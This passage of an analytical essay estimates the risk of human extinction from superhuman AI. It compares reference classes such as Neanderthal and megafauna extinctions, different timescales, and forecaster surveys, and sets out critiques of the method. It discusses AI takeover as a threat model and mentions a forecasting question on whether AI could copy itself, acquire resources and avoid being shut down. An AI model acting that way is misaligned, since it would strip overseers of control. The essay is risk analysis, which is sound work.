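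The rule also breaks down if we apply it directly to AI. If people had lived with superhuman AI for one year and survived, the formula would give a 91% chance of extinction in the next ten years, almost entirely because of the virtual event. Laplace's rule has the same weakness when evidence is scarce, and for superhuman AI the observation period hasn't started.

### Counting in generations

Generations may be a better unit than calendar years, because a species usually replaces another by leaving more descendants. With 25-year generations, 5,000 years is 200 generations, and an 80% loss over that period is about 0.8% per generation.

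If an AI generation lasts one year, the fifty-year risk becomes 1 − e^(−50 × 0.00805), or about 33%, and the ten-year risk is 7.7%. If superhuman AI arrived halfway through the fifty years, the risk over the remaining 25 generations would be about 18%.

One year may be too long for an AI generation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At that pace, 200 generations would take about 42 years, and the fifty-year risk would be 86%.

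That number isn't very reliable, because a new model release isn't much like a birth. Generations mattered to Neanderthals because Homo sapiens could become slightly more numerous in each one, but AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model without releasing a new one. If the resident population shrinks because it has too few surviving children to replace itself, the decline takes many of its own generations, however quickly the newcomer multiplies. Fifty years is only two human generations, so a decline as gradual as the Neanderthals' probably was couldn't finish in that time. An AI takeover within fifty years would have to happen some other way, such as through violence, disease or the loss of food supplies.

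### Freitas-Groff's two clocks

Freitas-Groff converts the rate per encounter into a risk for a given period with a multiplier between 0 and 100%, which represents the share of the total loss that would fall within that period. He sets the multiplier using two measures of time.

The first uses biological years and assumes that AI moves no faster than a living species. Homo sapiens caused practically no extinctions in its first fifty years, so the multiplier for human-caused losses is 0. He doesn't think an exact zero is realistic, but he gives it weight because a superhuman AI might need considerable time to change the world, for example to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

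The second clock runs on computation, and assumes that an intelligent being causes extinctions in proportion to the computations it has performed.

1. He estimates how much computation all human brains together had done by the time of the megafauna extinctions, and how much by the modern age. The figure per person comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra that compares AI systems with biological brains.
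2. He takes that report's best-guess forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive and how much computation it will have used by then.
3. He calculates how likely AI is to perform as much further computation as humanity had done, within ten or fifty years of its arrival.

To get the risk for a given period, he multiplies the rate per encounter by the probability that AI gets through the whole of the relevant human history within that period. For ten years, this probability is 24.7% if he uses the megafauna extinctions and about 22% if he uses modern ones. For fifty years, it is 100%. He ignores partial progress because his rough estimates left very little chance of it.

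He gives the two clocks equal weight over fifty years, so a human-caused rate falls by half. For example, the 50% loss of megafauna species becomes a 25% risk. His averages for the share of resources a newcomer controls do fall by half, from 12% eventually to 6% in fifty years. But his averages for extinction fall by only a quarter, from 8.9% over the newcomer's lifetime to 6.7% in fifty years, which suggests that he calculated them with about 75% of the weight on the computation clock. His ten-year average for extinction is 1.6%.

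The table applies each clock to the same 80% loss over 5,000 years. The last row uses equal weights for both periods.

| Clock | Time for AI to match 5,000 years | Risk in 10 years | Risk in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 5,000 years | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Generations of one year | 200 years | 7.7% | 33% |
| Generations of two and a half months | 42 years | 32% | 86% |
| Freitas-Groff's two clocks | Depends on computation | 10% | 40% |

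### What the pace of AI suggests

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the tasks are mostly in software.

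In January, METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon in its original measurements had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress in the skills needed for AI research was still fast but becoming harder to measure.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. This helps in converting a rate per encounter into a risk per decade or century, because that conversion depends more on the rate of change than on the level.

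But the doublings aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

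There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

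If AI does improve its own methods, each unit of computation will achieve more, so Freitas-Groff's computation clock runs too slowly. His ten-year multiplier also depends on an old forecast by Cotra, who has since found some of her newer forecasts too cautious. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about 5.

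Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI progress looks much slower in real work. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's, and he found that the gap was growing. AI also remains weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff judged none of them useful.

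None of this measures how fast AI could take land, energy or lives, which a clock for this comparison has to track. Software can improve in months, but power stations and factories take years to build. The biological clock sensibly reflects that delay, but its value of zero still seems too low because it assumes that AI would start where the first Homo sapiens did. A newcomer today could use industry that already exists. People with mines and guns, but without superhuman abilities, reduced the number of Grauer's gorillas by about 60% in 20 years. That suggests a slow clock that runs in decades, and gives some reason to put less than half the weight on zero over fifty years. Over ten years a low multiplier is easier to defend, at least while AI depends on people to run the power stations and chip factories.

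### The background rate for human species

The rates so far apply to species that had met a dangerous newcomer, but species also die out without one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated that background rate for people from the fact that Homo sapiens has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they rule out anything higher. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower still. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 per year.

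People can make this calculation only because their ancestors survived, which might make the past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. Even when they assumed that step was extremely unlikely, their main limits less than doubled. The limits failed only if science could hardly ever have developed early, which they find implausible because some African groups were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

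| Source of the rate | Chance of extinction in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Near-certain upper limit, 1 in 14,000 per year | 0.36% |
| Likely upper limit from Homo sapiens, 1 in 87,000 | 0.06% |
| Median hominin lifespan of 620,000 years | 0.006% |
| Highest mammal rate cited, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years | 0.009% |
| An 80% loss over 5,000 years | 1.6% |

The encounter rate is nearly 300 times the rate estimated from hominin lifespans. The true difference may be larger, because some of those lifespans belong to species that Homo sapiens probably helped drive extinct.

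Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and they name artificial general intelligence among the technologies that could bring new ones. Their example of a sudden rise in risk is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their highest limit.

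In a 2024 online argument, Vasco Grilo estimated the risk of human extinction from AI using the background extinction rate of mammals. Mammal species usually last about a million years, so he started from a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction per year. He then divided that by ten because people currently have tight control over AI development. This gives a risk of 0.0005% over fifty years, about 3,000 times lower than the constant-hazard estimate from extinct humans.

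Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI would probably kill everyone, answered that how long mammal species last was hardly relevant, since there had been no significant technology for 99.99% of the past million years. He thought it was more relevant that Homo sapiens had wiped out all the less intelligent hominids. Grilo replied that he was unsure whether extinction risk had risen in the past century, and cited his estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war was far lower than the annual extinction risk a wild mammal species normally faces. Grilo later bet Colbourn €10,000 that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027.

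Colbourn overstated the record, since only Neanderthals and Denisovans certainly met Homo sapiens, and nobody has shown that either was less intelligent. But he was right about the reference class. An average mammal species exists for nearly all its years without anything like Homo sapiens arriving, so its lifespan mostly reflects the extinction risk when there is no such newcomer. The dispute is about whether AI will be such a newcomer.

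Someone unsure which rate applies can weight each by how likely its case seems. With a 10% chance that AI is a newcomer of the kind that extinct humans met, the fifty-year risk on calendar time is about 0.17%, and almost all of it comes from that 10%. The background rate would contribute most of the risk only if that chance were below about 1 in 300.

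## How far each choice moves the implied risk from AI

The five choices are easier to compare from a fixed starting point. Suppose we count Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* as the trials, treat any disappearance as a loss, take Homo sapiens as the only newcomer, use Laplace's rule and look at the whole encounter. The next resident then has an 80% chance of disappearing. Other counts are more defensible, since nobody has shown that *Homo floresiensis* met Homo sapiens, but this one is simple and close to what people have in mind when they cite the Neanderthals as a warning.

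### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of the table changes one choice and keeps the other four as they were.

| Choice | New setting | Result | Compared with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Absorption doesn't count as loss | 40% | 2 times lower |
| Residents | *Homo floresiensis* left out | 75% | 1.1 times lower |
| Residents | Megafauna instead of humans | 52% | 1.5 times lower |
| Residents | Seven living great apes added | 33% | 2.4 times lower |
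| Residents | All mammals instead of humans | 4.5% | 18 times lower |
| Newcomers | Average of the eight great apes | 10% | 8 times lower |
| Newcomers | Average of about 450 primates | 0.18% | 450 times lower |
| Estimator | Raw frequency | 100% | 1.25 times higher |
| Estimator | Jeffreys estimate | 87.5% | 1.1 times higher |
| Estimator | One newcomer treated as one trial | 67% | 1.2 times lower |
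| Timescale | Fifty years, AI generations of two and a half months | 86% | 1.1 times higher |
| Timescale | Fifty years, Freitas-Groff's two clocks | 40% | 2 times lower |
| Timescale | Fifty years of calendar time, constant hazard | 1.6% | 50 times lower |
| Timescale | Fifty years of calendar time, rising hazard | 0.016% | 5,000 times lower |

The choice of timescale changes the estimate most, by a factor of up to 5,000, followed by the choices of newcomers (450), residents (18), outcome (2) and estimator (1.25). The largest factors need extreme settings. Reaching 0.016% requires assuming both that AI moves at the pace of Stone Age people and that the danger starts at zero. Averaging over 450 primates assumes that AI will almost certainly be as harmless as a lemur. Timescale and newcomers still have the largest effects under milder settings, where a constant hazard lowers the estimate 50-fold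 and averaging over the great apes lowers it eightfold.

The choice between Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate, which statisticians have argued about for longest, hardly matters here.

The choice of outcome ranks low, but that depends on the starting point. If we start from the seven living great apes, the estimate is 11% for extinction and 89% for loss of control, which is eight times as high. The effect of adding species also depends on the outcome. Adding the living apes to the three extinct kinds of human lowers the estimate from 80% to 33% if we count only disappearance, but raises it to 92% if we also count loss of control.

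Ratios also make increases in risk look small, because no probability can exceed 100%. Raising the risk from 80% to 95% multiplies it by only about 1.2 but cuts the chance of survival from 20% to 5%.

### Combining the choices

Changing several choices at once gives a much wider range.

| Combination | Implied risk |
|---|---|
| Three extinct humans and seven living apes, loss of control counted, whole encounter | 92% |
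| Megafauna, Freitas-Groff's two clocks, first fifty years | 26% |
| Megafauna averaged over the eight great apes, the same two clocks, first fifty years | About 3% |
| One loss among eighteen species of *Homo*, calendar time, first fifty years | 0.1% |

The last row takes the 10% that Laplace's rule gives for one loss in eighteen and spreads it over 5,000 years at a constant hazard. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 900, partly because the 92% is the chance that people ever lose control of their future, while the 0.1% is the chance that they die out within fifty years.

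Dividing the 0.1% by 450 primates lowers the estimate further, to about 0.0002%, or 1 in 450,000. Judging by median lifespans, a typical hominin species has about a 0.006% chance of dying out in any fifty years. The combined estimate therefore implies that people would be about 25 times safer after the arrival of superhuman AI than an ordinary hominin species was without it. That absurd result comes from using several versions of the same reassurance. The eighteen species include some that never met Homo sapiens, the primates include many that were never a threat, and using the slow clock means assuming that AI will be as gradual as the newcomers in the fossil record.

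### The chance that a newcomer arrives

Every figure so far assumes that people meet a newcomer with greater abilities. To get an overall risk, we multiply by the probability that one appears, ignoring the tiny background risk. We then have to adjust for the ways AI differs from the species in the record, above all that people design it.

Freitas-Groff suggests making such adjustments with odds, which compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't. This is convenient because an argument that is twice as likely to hold in worlds where people survive halves the odds of extinction.

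1. Start with three losses among the three extinct humans and seven living great apes. Laplace's rule gives 33%.
2. Use the two clocks to convert this to the first fifty years after AI surpasses people. The estimate halves to about 17%, which is odds of 1 to 5.
3. Suppose that people's control over AI's design halves those odds, to 1 to 10. The estimate is now 9%.
4. Multiply by a 90% chance that AI surpasses people this century. The result is about 8%.

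So there would be roughly an 8% chance that such AI arrives by 2100 and people die out within fifty years of its arrival. The third and fourth steps of the calculation are judgments.

The 90% comes from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study whose participants estimated when AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. AI could reach that level and still follow people's instructions. Homo sapiens never took instructions from Neanderthals, so an obedient AI wouldn't be a newcomer in the same sense.

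Suppose someone puts only a 10% chance on AI pursuing its own ends against people's wishes. The fourth step then gives a risk of 0.9%. But this person probably already allowed for human control over AI in choosing 10%, so halving the odds in the third step would count it twice. Without the third step, the risk is 1.7%.

A comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises another problem with adjusting for human control. With an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody acts, then adjust for an attempt to deflect it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it's unclear how much of that effort a starting estimate already includes.

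Other differences could raise the risk, such as AI being far more intelligent than any species in the record. AI would also compete with people for land and energy, though Freitas-Groff notes there is little empirical support for the biological theory that two similar species can't coexist.

### Freitas-Groff's averages

Freitas-Groff combined species with four other kinds of case to estimate the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2070. His estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03% or 4%, depending on the averaging method. The table gives his fifty-year results.

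| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes together | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For the geometric mean, he converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities. For example, two of his estimates for species are 50% for Homo sapiens and megafauna and 0.11% for the average primate. Their arithmetic mean is 25%. Their odds are 1 and about 0.0011, and the square root of the product is about 0.033, which corresponds to a probability of 3%.

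The geometric mean is very sensitive to low numbers. Adding a third estimate of one in a million lowers the arithmetic mean from 25% to 17%, but it lowers the geometric mean from 3% to 0.1%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next lowest estimate. The result then depends on how small that estimate happens to be.

Which average is better depends on what the estimates represent. The geometric mean is a common choice for pooling several forecasters' opinions about the same question, but the species estimates are more like competing hypotheses about how AI will behave. If AI is equally likely to act like Homo sapiens or like an average primate, the overall risk is halfway between the risks in those two cases, or 25%. This favours the arithmetic mean, and so the upper end of his range.

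But nearly all of that 25% comes from the single estimate of 50%, so the mean depends heavily on that estimate's weight. With a 10% weight on Homo sapiens instead of an even split, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. Freitas-Groff chose his weights partly by intuition, giving the most to the species class and the next most to other extinction threats, and invited readers to change them in his spreadsheet.

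His summary and detailed section also give different figures. For species over a fifty-year period, the means are 6.7% and 0.52% in the summary but 8.2% and 0.91% in the detailed section. The summary's arithmetic means for ten years and for a newcomer's whole lifetime are also about a fifth lower than the detailed ones, perhaps because he changed the weights between drafts. These differences are small compared with the 13-fold gap between the two kinds of average.

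A more serious inconsistency affects his headline estimate for takeover, the share of people's resources that AI would control, which is 16–26%. The 26% is a geometric mean over fifty years, but the geometric means in the same table are 0.8% for ten years and 3.3% for the AI's whole lifetime. No class's fifty-year figure is higher than its lifetime figure, so with the same weights the fifty-year mean should be at most 3.3%. The 26% looks like a spreadsheet error, but the arithmetic mean of 16% doesn't have this problem. The class for harm from AI systems has a smaller error, a geometric mean of 0.14% when its highest entry is 0.10%. That class has little weight, so the error can't have changed the extinction result much.

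Freitas-Groff concluded that the risk isn't a case of "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a minuscule probability because the stakes are enormous. He also concluded that most reference classes don't support a greater than even chance of doom. The exercise lowered his estimate of extinction risk, though his final estimate stayed above the figures in the report. One reader worried that the report would give a false sense of security, because AI could do things no animal could, such as removing oxygen from the air to stop machines from rusting. That is a fair reason to raise the estimate, but it depends on what AI would want and be able to do, which counting species can't test.

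### What forecasters have estimated

Direct forecasts of AI risk differ almost as much as the counts do. In 2022, the institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments did little to change either group's forecasts.

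In the 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the reasons by recruiting 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, 11 of them "concerned" and 11 "sceptical". The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

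During the project, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how common either view is.

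The two groups started from different base rates. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. In effect, the concerned group chose a reference class while the sceptics chose a clock. The concerned group's median is close to the 26% above for megafauna on Freitas-Groff's clocks, and the sceptics' median is close to the 0.1% for the genus *Homo* on calendar time. The match is partly luck, because the medians are for existential catastrophe, which covers more than extinction.

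Other answers also suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90%. But the median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a collapse in population and very low wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%.

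If the sceptics' 30% risk built up at a constant rate, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than twenty times their estimate of 0.12%. Some of that difference arises because the 30% covers a broader set of outcomes. The rest implies a hazard that rises over the centuries, which is the assumption that gave the lowest result in the sensitivity table.

Evidence arriving soon may not settle the matter, because answering the best question the participants found would close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes one question that worried both sides, which was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this had about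 a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. The experts applied the conditional step by answering separately for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. For *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute later put a similar question to four leading AI models and took the median of their answers.

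| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress is close to the premise of the second species argument, yet the experts' 10% is far below the 40% that the three extinct human species give for fifty years on Freitas-Groff's clocks. Going from 40% to 10% divides the odds of a loss by six. The gap is really wider, because the experts' 10% includes catastrophes that most people survive. Either the median expert thinks AI has much less in common with Homo sapiens than the count assumes, or doesn't start from other species at all.

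The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, which is a good reason to take such forecasts seriously on questions that will be resolved soon, but a weaker one for 2100. The models also learned from human writing about AI risk, so their higher figures may partly repeat what worried people have written.

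Some people inside AI companies give higher estimates. The institute reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays a BBC report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that data doesn't support. A count of species at least lets a reader see where the number came from and change it. But a percentage from a formula could sound even more authoritative, even though it still depends mostly on the choices in the first table.

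### Whether any reference class is usable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They describe a spectrum of how well the past predicts the future, with coin tosses at one end. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers an insurer uses, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to predict. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. They argue that extinction from AI is far more unusual than any of these.

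They name animal extinctions as one of the failed attempts to find a reference class, because such cases give no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They're right on both points, which are the third and fourth steps of the worked example, and the species record supplied neither number. But the record is relevant to what happens to residents once a far more capable newcomer is pursuing its own ends. The loss of half the world's megafauna is decent evidence that a newcomer can wipe out other species without wanting to.

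Their objection is stronger as a standard for public policy. A government that restricts people's freedom based on a probability should be able to explain that probability to them. An estimate doesn't meet that standard if reasonable-sounding changes to the count move it by a factor of 900. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader replied that people who can't estimate the risk also can't be confident that restrictions would raise it.

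They also doubt that forecasters' track records can help. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, one common scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking the more accurate forecaster first. So a good record can't show whether someone's 1% should have been 0.01%.

That argument works best for small probabilities. Someone who habitually gave 20% to events with a true chance of 0.12% would look wrong within a few dozen questions. We can't test forecasters this way on superhuman AI, because we again lack a reference class of past cases.

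A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends giving a range when uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. In its example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that one side has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two shows how much you don't know.

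We can treat the ten close relatives of Homo sapiens in the same way. Seven are alive, so at most three died out because of Homo sapiens. The evidence for this is reasonably good only for the Neanderthals. The belief is therefore 10% and the plausibility 30%. This range reflects the uncertainty about what happened to those species better than a single figure would, but it leaves out the larger uncertainty about whether AI resembles Homo sapiens.

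Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, also objected to people who use a base rate to end a discussion, in his essay "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter". When someone points out a difference between the new case and the old ones, these people reply that base rates work even when they feel wrong. Freitas-Groff largely accepts this objection and says that a reference class should start the conversation.

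The combinations above also support his reply to the charge of "reference-class tennis", that even a wide spread of estimates is informative. A fifty-year extinction risk below 1% requires using something close to calendar time, averaging over many harmless primates, or counting small creatures that Homo sapiens hardly affected. A risk well above 50% requires both treating all three extinct humans as losses and assuming that AI moves about as fast as its developers release new models. People can use evidence to argue about each of these choices, for example by measuring how quickly AI systems acquire their own factories and power supplies.
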